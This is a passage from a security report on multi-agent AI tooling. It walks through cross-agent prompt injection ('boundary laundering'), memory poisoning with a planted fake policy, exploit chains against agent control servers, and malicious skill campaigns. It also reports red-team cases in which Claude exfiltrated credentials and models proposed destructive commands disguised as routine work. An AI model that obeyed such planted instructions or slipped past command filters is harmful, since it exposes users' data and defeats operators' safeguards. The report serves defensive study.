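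Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when agents work together, even if every agent uses it. They put a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so the planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

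The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general problem. Suppose one agent in a hierarchy reads untrusted text. If it has a sub-agent, some user request will lead it to put that text into the sub-agent's instructions. If it has only a parent, it can pass the text up in an answer, and the parent can send it back in the next instruction. The proof assumes only that the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool, which is much of the reason for connecting them.

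The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of data. The software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving planner never sees the data. The table gives averages for five models, with attacks and ordinary work measured in separate tests.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Fewer ordinary tasks completed, all models | Fewer ordinary tasks completed, two strongest models |
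|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14.3 points |

CaMeL itself causes most of the drop in performance, and separating the messages adds little to it. The planner has to choose all its steps before seeing any data, so it can't add a step when a result requires one. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the rest of the plan used it.

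Hostile data can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes, and the current software can miss some indirect influences. Multi-CaMeL also works only in a hierarchy where each agent has one parent. AX and agmsg let any agent write to any other, and nobody has yet extended the method to such systems or to shared memory.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes a less rigid division, in which an agent keeps some of its tools after reading untrusted text but faces tighter limits. This might let agents do some of the work that a stricter division prevents.

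### Filters and expiry dates for memory

Software can check each entry before it goes into memory, but an entry that looks harmless alone may become harmful when an agent retrieves it with other entries or meets a certain trigger. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing filters of this kind were much less effective against anything other than direct attacks.

Saving less to memory would give attackers less to poison, but it would also make agents less capable. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents perform better on long tasks when they readily save and retrieve entries, but that doing so creates more openings for attack.

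An expiry date would limit how long a dormant instruction stays in memory. There seem to be no published measurements of how well this works, but copying is a likely weakness. If a memory system deletes entries after a week, a copy that an agent makes on the sixth day lasts another week. To prevent this, the copy would have to keep the original's expiry date, which requires the same tracking of origins as information-flow control. Agents would also have to relearn useful facts, such as how to run a project's tests, unless the developer checked those notes and exempted them from expiry.

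## Control servers open to strangers and to other users

A control server starts agents, runs tools and changes settings directly when it accepts a request. An attacker who can get a request accepted doesn't need to trick a model into following a hostile instruction, such as one in a bug report, so training models to resist prompt injection doesn't help against this attack.

### Five checks on a request

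Suppose the developer's connecting tool has a control server on the laptop, and a request arrives to start an agent with certain settings. Five checks should come before the server acts on it:

1. Network address: can the sender reach the server at all? Other computers can't connect to a server at 127.0.0.1, but one that listens at 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the computer is on, including a café's Wi-Fi.
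2. Login: has the sender proved who they are, with a password, token or key?
3. Browser origin: if a browser sent the request, which website's code created it? The developer's browser runs on the laptop, so a stranger's web page may be able to send requests to 127.0.0.1.
4. Permission for this object: may this user change this particular agent, session or project?
5. Permission for this command: may this user make the server run a program? Someone who can rename an agent doesn't necessarily need that right.

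Most of the flaws below have a CVE number, which is an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10. The score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has exploited it.

### Ruflo: open to the network, with no login

CVE-2026-59726, the flaw that left Ruflo's MCP bridge open without a login, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Noma Labs found the flaw and named it RufRoot. Ruflo's default setup also exposed the MongoDB database to the network. Mote notes in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that strangers on the internet could reach only some installations because others were behind firewalls.

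One of the bridge's 233 tools runs shell commands. Ruflo's list of forbidden commands applied only to the "autopilot" feature, according to *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026), a probably machine-written article that quotes Noma's post. Requests sent straight to the bridge skipped the list, so a single request could run a command inside Ruflo's container.

Noma demonstrated the whole attack in eight automated steps, on a default installation that it had set up on a rented Amazon server. An attacker could do three kinds of damage:

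- Run programs. The attacker could run any shell command as the container's "node" user, install a backdoor, and start groups of agents that the victim would pay for.
- Read secrets. The container's environment variables held keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter, and MongoDB held users' conversations.
- Alter records. The attacker could change the database, clear the shell history to hide the intrusion, and plant entries in AgentDB to influence what the agents produce later.

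For the AgentDB step, Noma planted a fake company policy about SOC 2, a common standard for security audits. The policy instructed the AI to include an address controlled by the attacker in every deployment script, a program that installs software on a company's servers. A user who asked for such a script weeks later could receive one that contacted the attacker. The *AutoRedClaw* results suggest that how often a model would follow such an instruction depends heavily on the model and the harness.

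Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, merged a fix within hours. In version 3.16.3, the bridge listens only at 127.0.0.1 by default, and the operator must set a token before opening it to a wider network. The shell tool is off by default, MongoDB requires a login, and only websites on an approved list can use the bridge through a browser. Cohen also added automated tests to stop the old defaults from coming back.

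Turning off only the shell tool would not have been enough, because the bridge also offers tools for managing agents and memory. A firewall might not have been enough either. NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists an overly permissive policy towards other websites among the weaknesses, so a web page open in the operator's browser might have reached the bridge from behind the firewall.

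### Why the update leaves poisoned memory in place

Updating Ruflo replaces the program but keeps its data, so that agents don't lose their memories with each new version. Entries planted in AgentDB therefore survive the update, and the repaired program uses them like any others. Mote quotes Ruflo's advisory: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) describes this persistence as a new class of risk, though updating an ordinary web application doesn't repair altered database records either. An altered record in AgentDB can have wider effects than a false price in a shop's database, because a false policy can affect every script the agents write.

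Planted entries are also harder to find than a changed price, because the system may have reworded or copied them. Mote, who works for the security testing company Synack, points out that investigators may be unable to prove they have found every copy. He would rather rebuild the system if he couldn't establish that the memory was sound. However, a rebuild discards everything useful that the agents have saved.

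### Paperclip: an account that anyone could create

Paperclip is an open-source control server for what its developers call "zero-human companies". Each company is a group of agents with tasks and settings. Unlike Ruflo's bridge, Paperclip had a login in its "authenticated" mode, but a stranger could get through it. Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, describes the flaw, CVE-2026-41679, which also has a severity of 10.0. The attack went as follows:

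1. A stranger created an account. Paperclip allowed this by default and didn't verify email addresses.
2. The stranger requested a long-lasting key for Paperclip's command-line program and approved the request themselves. The key gave "board-level" access, one step below an administrator.
3. With this key, the stranger imported a company from a file. Only an administrator could create a new company directly, but importing one required only board-level access.
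4. The imported company contained an agent whose settings named a command to run. When the stranger woke the agent, Paperclip ran the command with the server's own rights.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41679* describes an attack that takes six requests in total and requires no action from the victim. The attacker needs only the server's address.

Paperclip's developers intended agents to be able to run commands, but they mistakenly treated importing an agent as only a transfer of data, when it could also install a program. Layani's general rule is that agent configuration is code, which seems right for any file that can specify a command. Developers who would never run a stranger's program might still import an agent from one because they don't recognize the same risk.

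Version 2026.416.0 requires an administrator for both ways of creating a company. Layani reports that open registration remains available because new users need it to get started. An operator who doesn't expect strangers should turn it off, since anyone with an account could exploit a future mistake in the permissions.

The same version added missing access checks to several kinds of request, fixing flaws with a combined severity of 8.3. One flaw let a caller read another company's data, but only if the caller knew the identifier of a particular run. Others disclosed the server's version and settings, which could help an attacker choose a method. These flaws arose because Paperclip passed on requests from unidentified senders and relied on the code for each function to refuse them. If a programmer forgot one check, that function was open to everyone. Refusing such requests by default, as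 Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975, makes this kind of mistake much less dangerous, because a forgotten rule then blocks legitimate users, who will probably report the problem.

### How a web page can reach a local server

Network-AI coordinates agents through a "blackboard", a shared record that they all read and write. Its MCP server runs on the developer's own computer. Shree explains in *An npm Package for AI Agent Orchestration Just Shipped* that two poor defaults together exposed the server to websites. The server's secret was empty by default, and an empty secret turned off the login. The server also allowed any website to read its replies through the browser.

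A web page that the developer opened while Network-AI was running could therefore use all 22 of its tools, which can change the configuration, start agents, edit the blackboard, and create or cancel the tokens that control agents' permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-46701* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 7.6. If the developer with the three-agent laptop followed a link in a bug report, the page could write on the blackboard that version 2.4 is ready to publish. The publishing agent would find this in the project's own records, with no sign that it came from a website.

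It took several attempts to close the server. Before version 5.1.3, it accepted tool calls without a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42856* (2026). Version 5.4.5 stopped other websites from using it but kept the empty secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-48814* (2026) records that versions up to 5.7.1 still authorised every request by default. This later entry has a higher severity score, 9.1, partly on the assumption that an attack doesn't require anyone to open a web page. Shree had advised developers to install 5.4.5 and set their own secret, and those who only installed the update still had no login.

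GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Network-Ai package* lists another flaw in Network-AI, this time in its "approval inbox", where a person reviews actions that agents want to take. The inbox had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could approve the actions, including an attacker who had requested them.

Paperclip's local mode had a different browser problem, rated 9.6 for severity. The server listened only at 127.0.0.1 and treated every request as the administrator's. Layani got past the address restriction with DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates website names into network addresses. The attacker's website name pointed to both the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1. The browser loaded a page from the attacker's server, which then went offline. When the page made another request, the browser tried 127.0.0.1 instead and reached Paperclip.

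The website's name had not changed, so the browser treated Paperclip as part of the attacker's site and let the page read Paperclip's replies. The page could then import an agent and run a command with the developer's rights. Network-AI's restriction on other websites would not stop this, because the browser would treat the page and the server as the same website.

Paperclip's fix checks the website name that the browser includes in each request. A redirected request still carries the name of the attacker's site, so the server rejects it. Layani lists version 0.3.1 as having this fix, but recommends 2026.416.0 or later for all users. Requiring a login would also have protected both tools, provided the hostile page could not get the token. Running a tool only on one's own machine is therefore a poor reason to leave its login off.

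### Omnigent: permission for one session, control of a shared agent

Omnigent is meant for teams, and its flaw, CVE-2026-62674, concerned people who had a genuine login. Suppose a team uses a shared agent for code review and gives a contractor permission to edit one session that uses it. Before version 0.3.0, the contractor could take over the agent for everyone:

1. The contractor asked the server to replace the agent in that session.
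2. The server confirmed that the contractor could edit the session. It did not check whether the agent belonged only to that session.
3. The contractor's replacement became the shared agent. Its settings included a new local MCP server, which meant a command for the computer to run.
4. When a colleague later started a session with the shared agent, Omnigent's runner ran the contractor's command.

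According to the flaw's CVE record, the command ran with the runner's permissions and could expose files, credentials and internal services. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. It was harder to exploit than Ruflo's because the attacker needed an account with edit access and had to wait for a colleague to start a session. But a company with dozens of contractors may have many people with that access.

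Omnigent's policies on tool calls probably wouldn't have blocked the command, because the runner executes it when starting the MCP server, before any agent has called one of the server's tools.

Commercial platforms can have similar problems. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

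### Naming an MCP server means running a program

The contractor's attack relied on a normal feature of MCP. To use a local server over stdio, the harness starts the program named in the setting, with the arguments listed there. Nothing in the setting proves that the program is an MCP server. Anyone who can write the setting can name a different program, and the harness will run it with the harness's own permissions.

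*MCP Connect* is a program that makes local MCP servers available over a network. GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) explains that the program had no login by default and started any program the caller named. The caller could therefore run any command on the computer without exploiting another flaw.

Agent Zero, the open-source agent that did better than OpenClaw in the tests of what sub-agents inherit, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-30624. BeyondMachines reports that Agent Zero's MCP code didn't properly check the parameters it received, so an attacker could send a request that ran system commands and gave access to local files and the network. The security company OX Security included the flaw in a group that it traced to the design of MCP. A well-behaved model can't prevent this attack, because the commands run before the model can act.

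According to daily.dev, OX Security reported more than 30 such flaws across several products, and ten of the flaws had CVE numbers at the time. OX and Anthropic disagree about who should fix the problem. Anthropic and the maintainers of other frameworks regard the behaviour as intentional and leave it to developers to control which commands their applications accept. OX replies that few developers do this, and wants Anthropic's software kits to block risky programs such as the bash shell by default.

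Anthropic is right that a method for starting local programs has to start programs, but it becomes dangerous when an untrusted person can choose which program. OX is also right that a safer default would protect developers who never consider this risk. However, its proposed restriction would have limited effect because many MCP servers run on Python or Node.js, and both can do almost anything a shell can. It would be safer to let only administrators add or change a local MCP server, and to show them the full command first. OX's figure of 200,000 potentially vulnerable installations, which BeyondMachines reports, is best read as an estimate of how widely the design is used, not of how many installations accept commands from strangers.

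An agent can also misuse a setting that contains a command. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) describes a Paperclip flaw with a severity of 8.8. Anyone with an agent's API key could change a command in the settings for that agent's workspace, and Paperclip would run it on the server. Agents hold these keys for their ordinary work, so an attacker might have been able to run commands on the server that controls all the agents by putting hostile text in a document that one of them read. A firewall would not prevent this, because the agent already has access to the server and a valid login. Version 2026.416.0 fixes this flaw too.

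### OpenClaw's shared sessions

Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0 let several people work with the same assistant. Critics object that the sessions have no network or file boundaries between participants. A teammate's role can limit what they do through OpenClaw's interface, but the agent acts with the same permissions for everyone. If one teammate has the agent save a customer list, another may be able to have the agent read it or send it elsewhere.

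OpenClaw largely agrees with this description and warns in its trust model that roles don't isolate users from one another. The disagreement is about whether this is good enough for a product aimed at teams.

Under OpenClaw's rules, a teammate who reads a colleague's file through the agent has not crossed a security boundary. Omnigent's maintainers treated a comparable problem as a severe vulnerability because their software was supposed to keep permission for one session separate from permission for a shared agent. OpenClaw's position is consistent and clearly documented, but someone who sees named roles in the interface could easily expect more separation than those roles provide.

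The sessions add little risk from colleagues in a small team whose members already share the same files and accounts. A company that also wants to admit contractors or clients should give each group its own gateway, under a separate operating-system account or on another machine. Each gateway should also have its own credentials, or an agent in one group could still use another group's online accounts.

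### Which flaws attackers have used

Langflow, an open-source program for building agents and connecting them into workflows, is the only tool in this section with a reported attack by criminals or spies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* that attackers exploited Langflow's flaw CVE-2026-33017 within 20 hours of its disclosure.

Most people don't check for updates often enough to install a fix within 20 hours of a disclosure. If a developer checks once a week and the disclosure comes at a random time, the chance that the next check falls within 20 hours is 20/168, or about 12%. With daily checks, it is 83%. Updating late still helps because the first attacks don't reach every installation at once, but owners have much more time if strangers can't reach their servers.

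The evidence for the other flaws comes from researchers' demonstrations and public advisories:

| Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruflo, CVE-2026-59726 | 10.0 | 3.16.3 | Noma demonstrated the full attack on its own installation |
| Paperclip, CVE-2026-41679 | 10.0 | 2026.416.0 | Oasis Security demonstrated it, and a ready-made attack is public |
| Paperclip, web page attack | 9.6 | 0.3.1 | Oasis Security demonstrated it |
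| Network-AI, CVE-2026-46701 | 7.6 | 5.4.5, but incompletely | The advisory includes a working test |
| Omnigent, CVE-2026-62674 | 9.0 | 0.3.0 | Public advisory |
| Agent Zero, CVE-2026-30624 | No score given | No version given | OX Security reported it |

MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* includes a 9 July assessment of the Ruflo vulnerability by CISA, the US cyber-defence agency. CISA knew of no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected component. Noma published its detailed account on 29 July, so CISA's assessment doesn't cover the period when attackers had the most information. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726*, a page from a company that sells update software, also reports no verified attacks. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who cleared the history as Noma did might leave little for the owner to find.

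Paperclip's users had longer to prepare, because the update came out on 16 April, nearly 16 weeks before Oasis Security published the technical details. However, Field Effect's *Technical details disclosed for a max-severity Paperclip vulnerability* (2026) reports that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and attacking computers, now has a module for CVE-2026-41679. Attackers no longer need to understand how the flaw works, so any Paperclip server that is still out of date and open to the internet is easy to attack.

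### Recovering after a server compromise

The order of recovery matters because a step taken too early may have to be repeated. Field Effect recommends the same checks for owners who find signs of an attack and for those who can't tell whether anyone got in. For a control server that strangers could reach, the sequence would be:

1. Disconnect the server and stop its agents. Ruflo's owners should block ports 3001 and 27017, which serve the bridge and the database. Before deleting anything, they should copy the logs and the memory store, since these may be the only record of what the attacker did.
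2. Update the software. SC Media advises rebuilding Ruflo's containers from a clean image, which also removes any backdoor installed inside them. A container that is already running keeps using the old program until someone replaces it.
3. Replace every credential that the server or its agents could read. The owner should cancel the old ones immediately but create new ones only after the update, or the attacker could steal those too.
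4. Inspect the memory and settings. This includes AgentDB and MongoDB in Ruflo, and imported companies, unfamiliar accounts and long-lasting keys in Paperclip. Omnigent's owners should compare shared agents with the originals and check which MCP programs they start. An update may close the way in and still leave all of these in place.
5. Restart the agents. An agent that starts before the inspection could read a planted instruction and copy it into files that the owner has already checked.

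A backup can make the fourth step much quicker, but only if it predates the intrusion. Ruflo's bridge was open by default from installation, so an owner may have no backup that is certainly clean. In that case, the owner can either read through the memory entry by entry or start again with an empty store.

If strangers could reach the control server while the three agents on the laptop worked under it, the developer should also check every release that the publishing agent made during that time, because other people may already have installed them.

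## Shared skills, plugins and packages

A developer who installs an add-on for one agent may end up giving it to all three. How it reaches the others depends on the type of add-on.

A skill stores its instructions in `SKILL.md`. If the developer puts the skill's folder where all three harnesses look for skills, each agent can load the instructions when a task seems to need them. A plugin is code that a harness or connecting tool loads into its own process, so a plugin in the message broker could read or change every message. An MCP server receives the details of each call and returns text that enters the caller's prompt, so one server registered with three harnesses can influence all three agents. A package update can replace the connecting tool itself, and the new version runs under the developer's login the next time the tool starts.

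### Hostile add-ons and careless ones

An add-on can be dangerous because its author intended harm or made a mistake. A developer who finds a malicious add-on should delete it and replace every credential it could read, but an add-on with an accidental flaw often needs only an update.

Many alarming figures mix skills that have security problems with skills that are malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a check by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from two catalogues, including OpenClaw's public catalogue, ClawHub. Snyk found at least one security problem in 1,467 skills (36.8%), but confirmed malicious content in only 76 (1.9%). *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) nevertheless gives 36.8% as ClawHub's rate of malicious skills.

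### Cisco's test of a popular skill

In January 2026, Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco ran a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in OpenClaw. The skill told the agent to run a command that silently sent data to the skill author's server. It also included a prompt injection to make the agent do this without asking. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical, and the team concluded that "OpenClaw fails decisively".

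Cisco described the skill as "functionally malware", but 404 Media reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had released a skill of that name as an experiment. According to The Stack, he designed its backdoor to be harmless. He pushed its download count above 4,000 by repeatedly requesting the file, which took it to the top of the charts. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped. The test is good evidence that OpenClaw would follow a hostile skill's instructions, but one test can't show how common such skills are.

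The security company Silverfort found another way to fake download counts. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* explains that the normal download route limited repeated requests, but an exposed function behind it did not. The inflated counts also made OpenClaw agents more likely to choose the skill when they searched the catalogue themselves.

### What researchers found in the catalogues

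The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, came to light on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that within days the security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole API keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old.

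The table compares three studies that tried to confirm which skills were malicious. Zhao and colleagues cite the first, by Koi Security. The third, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers two other catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.

| Study | Skills examined | How the researchers judged malice | Malicious | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Security audit | 341 (11.9%) | ClawHub removed them or marked them as malicious |
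| Zhao and colleagues, April | 66,157 on ClawHub | Scanner, test runs, then manual review | 627 (0.9%) | 604 were gone by 15 July |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on two other catalogues | Pattern search, sandbox runs with fake credentials, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) | The catalogues removed all of them |

These percentages depend heavily on a few attackers. In the April study, two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Without those accounts, the rate would be 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute 54% of their malicious skills to one attacker, who used a template to imitate known brands.

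The counts from the two larger studies, by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues reviewed only the 2,473 skills their scanner flagged. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds. They checked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, and 93% contained triggers that had not gone off in that time.

Most of the known attacks disguise malware as another program that the skill needs. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 607 of them. Developers can avoid many of these attacks by refusing any skill with instructions to paste an unexplained command into a terminal.

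### Flaws in honest MCP servers

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers and found 253 distinct vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities affected 343 tools in 118 (43%) of the servers.

The researchers' program starts from a server's description of each tool. If a tool should open only files in the project folder, for example, the program tries file names that lead outside that folder and checks whether the tool accepts them. The program reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers then reviewed these by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates.

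| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Returns hostile text without making it safe | 115 |
| Opens files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Lets a caller forge log entries | 58 |
| Contacts network addresses it should refuse | 7 |
| Sends out data it should keep | 5 |
| Lets a caller run system commands | 3 |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

About two-thirds of the flaws involve returned text or log entries, which usually do less damage on their own, so the total overstates the danger. The 64 file flaws are more worrying on the three-agent laptop, where a tool meant for project files could open the registry token. The flaws in published advisories are more serious. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 confirmed flaws, 14 of them rated critical, perhaps because people are more likely to report the worst ones.

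The 43% also applies only to the servers that Ananto and colleagues selected. From 13,875 catalogue records, they kept servers written in Python or JavaScript that had at least ten stars and at least one tool that worked in their test setup. This left out many servers that need a login, including some that connect to valuable accounts.

A server can't rely on the model to send it safe requests. Researchers asked models to repeat text written in the format of a tool call, and the surrounding software ran it as a real call. This worked with all six agent libraries they tried, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

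Some servers damaged the test computer. One deleted files outside its folder, and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own. On the laptop, closing sessions this way could shut down the other agents. The study didn't cover systems where one agent's tool result becomes another agent's input, so it may miss flaws that appear only when agents work together.

### A configuration file that runs commands

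PraisonAI runs teams of agents, and a project can define its team in a file named `agents.yaml`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026) explains that PraisonAI passed text from this file, from workflow files and from the model's tool calls straight to the shell. A shell treats some punctuation marks as the start of a new command, so anyone who could write that text could add their own commands. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 9.6.

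This is especially dangerous in an automated build, where a server downloads and tests each proposed change to a project. Suppose the developer's build uses PraisonAI:

1. A stranger proposes a change that includes an edited `agents.yaml`.
2. The build server downloads the change and starts PraisonAI.
3. PraisonAI reads the file and passes the stranger's text to the shell.
4. The shell runs the stranger's command with the build server's rights, which may include access to publishing credentials.

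The attacker doesn't have to trick a model, and the command can run before anyone has reviewed the change. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-488* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which an attacker could use a malicious workflow file to take full control of an automated build.

GCVE's *GHSA-2763-CJ5R-C79M* (2026) dates the first advisory to 8 April, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-40088* lists version 4.5.121 as the fix. Updating is necessary, but it also makes sense to keep credentials out of any build that tests changes from unknown contributors. Paperclip's imported agents carried a similar risk because they could include commands in what looked like a settings file.

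### Fake copies and abandoned names

Attackers also copy the names of popular tools. The Stack reports that the security company Aikido found a fake Clawdbot extension for the code editor VS Code that installed a trojan, a malicious program posing as a useful one. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February, posing as tools such as trading bots and social media tools. OpenClaw changed its name twice that week, which probably made it harder for users to tell real tools from fake ones.

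A stranger can also take over a genuine add-on. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examines two catalogues, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, that link to skills on GitHub. If a skill's author renames their GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put a malicious skill at the old address. The researchers found 121 skills exposed this way through seven repositories, and reserved the account names so that attackers couldn't take them. The most popular of these skills on Skills.sh had 2,032 downloads. ClawHub stores its own copies of skills, which makes this attack much harder.

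A stolen publisher credential would be harder to notice than either of these, because the malicious version would arrive as a normal update from the right address. If this happened to a connecting tool, the attacker's code would run inside the program that carries the agents' messages.

### What a scan, a signature or a review proves

A clean scan shows that the scanner detected nothing harmful in the files it read. ClawHub began using VirusTotal and its own ClawScan after the February attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. One hid its malware in a file with 22 MB of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. Another company had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit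 42 reported them.

Scanners often disagree. *After the Party* found that ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. In the same study, people judged a sample from a pool of 276 skills. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of those that needed a closer look, and the other two caught 25% and 22%. This category includes more than malware, so the figures don't give the share of attacks that each scanner misses.

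False alarms are also common. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills. The researchers also compared 2,887 flagged skills from other sources with the projects they came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. An attacker could build a convincing project around a hostile skill, so the true number of hostile skills may be higher. Scan results are therefore most useful for deciding which skills a person should read first.

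A signature shows whose key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show that the file is safe, and the twelve ClawHavoc accounts could have signed every one of their skills. Signatures help against fake copies and takeovers of abandoned names if the developer already knows which key to expect and nobody has stolen that key.

Pinning a version means installing one exact copy and refusing automatic updates. A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the developer chose. This blocks hostile updates but also security fixes, so a project pinned to PraisonAI 4.5.120 would remain vulnerable. Pinning also doesn't cover anything the add-on downloads while running. One of Unit 42's five skills gave financial advice using a list of products it fetched from its publisher's server each time. The publisher could change the recommendations, and the commission earned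 from them, without updating the installed skill.

A reviewed list shows that someone examined and approved a particular version of each item. Its value depends on the reviewer's skill and the time available. Reviewing the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June at 15 minutes each would take one person about 16,300 hours, or nine years of full-time work. But *After the Party* found that the top 1% of skills received 21% of all downloads, and reviewing those 652 would take about 163 hours, or roughly a month of work. If reviewers started with the most downloaded skills, attackers who faked their download counts would also have their own skills reviewed sooner.

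Installing an add-on for only one agent can limit the damage it does, though it doesn't show that the add-on is safe. For example, if only a testing agent has a skill, a publishing agent won load the skill's instructions. But if both agents share a login, the skill's scripts can still read the publishing agent's files or copy the skill into that agent's folder. Per-agent installation is therefore a weak barrier unless the agents also have separate accounts or sandboxes.

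### Open code and volunteer review

Open code makes much of this research possible. Ananto and colleagues could test 273 servers without asking permission because anyone can download and run them. Outsiders also reported the flaws in Ruflo and PraisonAI, and both projects released fixes.

But publishing code doesn't mean anyone reads it. In June, 78% of ClawHub's skills had no stars or comments. Reading a skill's code is also not enough. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the problems in the malicious skills they studied in `SKILL.md` files, and O'Reilly points out that a harmless-looking instruction can have different effects depending on how the model interprets it.

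Volunteers have limited time to act on the flaws outsiders find. In January, Steinberger described OpenClaw as a free hobby project less than three months old and complained that security researchers were demanding payment for reporting flaws. The project has since added scanners and outside partners, but *After the Party* reports that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June, and that ClawHub stopped showing the text of users' comments. A user who discovers that a skill steals passwords can therefore no longer warn others in a comment on its page.

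## Sandboxes, command filters and human approval

Some hostile add-ons and messages will get past every check, so a developer also needs to limit what an agent can do after an attacker has hijacked it. Five barriers are common:

| Barrier | Who or what enforces it | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model | Anything the developer's login allows |
| Filter on command text | The harness, before it passes a command to the shell | Run commands that the filter misjudges, run hostile scripts, and use tools that the filter doesn't cover |
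| Approval prompt | The developer | Anything that needs no approval, and anything the developer approves by mistake |
| Separate operating-system account | The operating system | Use everything that account can reach, read files that are open to all users, and connect to local and internet services |
| Container or virtual machine | The operating system for a container, and a program called a hypervisor for a virtual machine | Change the files inside, use the credentials inside, contact permitted addresses, and perhaps escape through a software flaw |

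The first three work only if a model, a program or a person judges each action correctly. The last two set limits in advance that apply regardless of the reason for an action.

An instruction to the agent is the weakest of the five controls. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a hostile prompt. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Limits on file and network access would have helped, but a rule to obey only the user would not have, because the request came from the user.

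A separate account for the testing agent would protect the publishing agent's token file, but it wouldn't restrict the testing agent's network access. The testing agent could still upload anything it can read, or connect to a control server that listens on 127.0.0.1 and requires no login.

### Why reading a command is not enough

A command filter checks each command an agent proposes against a list of dangerous patterns. In June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents left the step between the agent and the shell open to attack.

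The basic problem with command filters is that a shell changes a command before running it. The shell removes some punctuation, replaces variable names with their values, and runs any nested commands before it determines which program to start and what arguments to pass. A filter that reads the original text is therefore checking something different from what the shell will run. Longer lists of patterns don't solve this, because there are too many ways to write the same action.

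"Ten of 11" covers several kinds of failure, and only five of the ten agents had a command filter that failed:

| Design | Agents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Missed most or all test commands, including 16 of 16 in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
| Filter that first splits the command into words | Cline (an optional filter), Roo Code | Missed 2 of 13 in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
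| No filter, only an approval prompt | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | No protection in "local mode", which runs commands directly on the computer |

A real attack also needs the model to propose the harmful command and the harness to run it without human approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the live tests, refused direct requests for destructive commands but often proposed the same commands when they looked like routine project work. Automatic approval is common on build servers, where nobody is present to approve commands. In Aider, a settings file inside a hostile project could turn on automatic test runs without the user enabling them.

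The survey shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how often attackers would succeed in ordinary use. It also didn't test closed-source agents.

### What Continue did differently

Continue, a coding assistant, was the only agent whose filter held up in its default mode. It checks a command in five steps:

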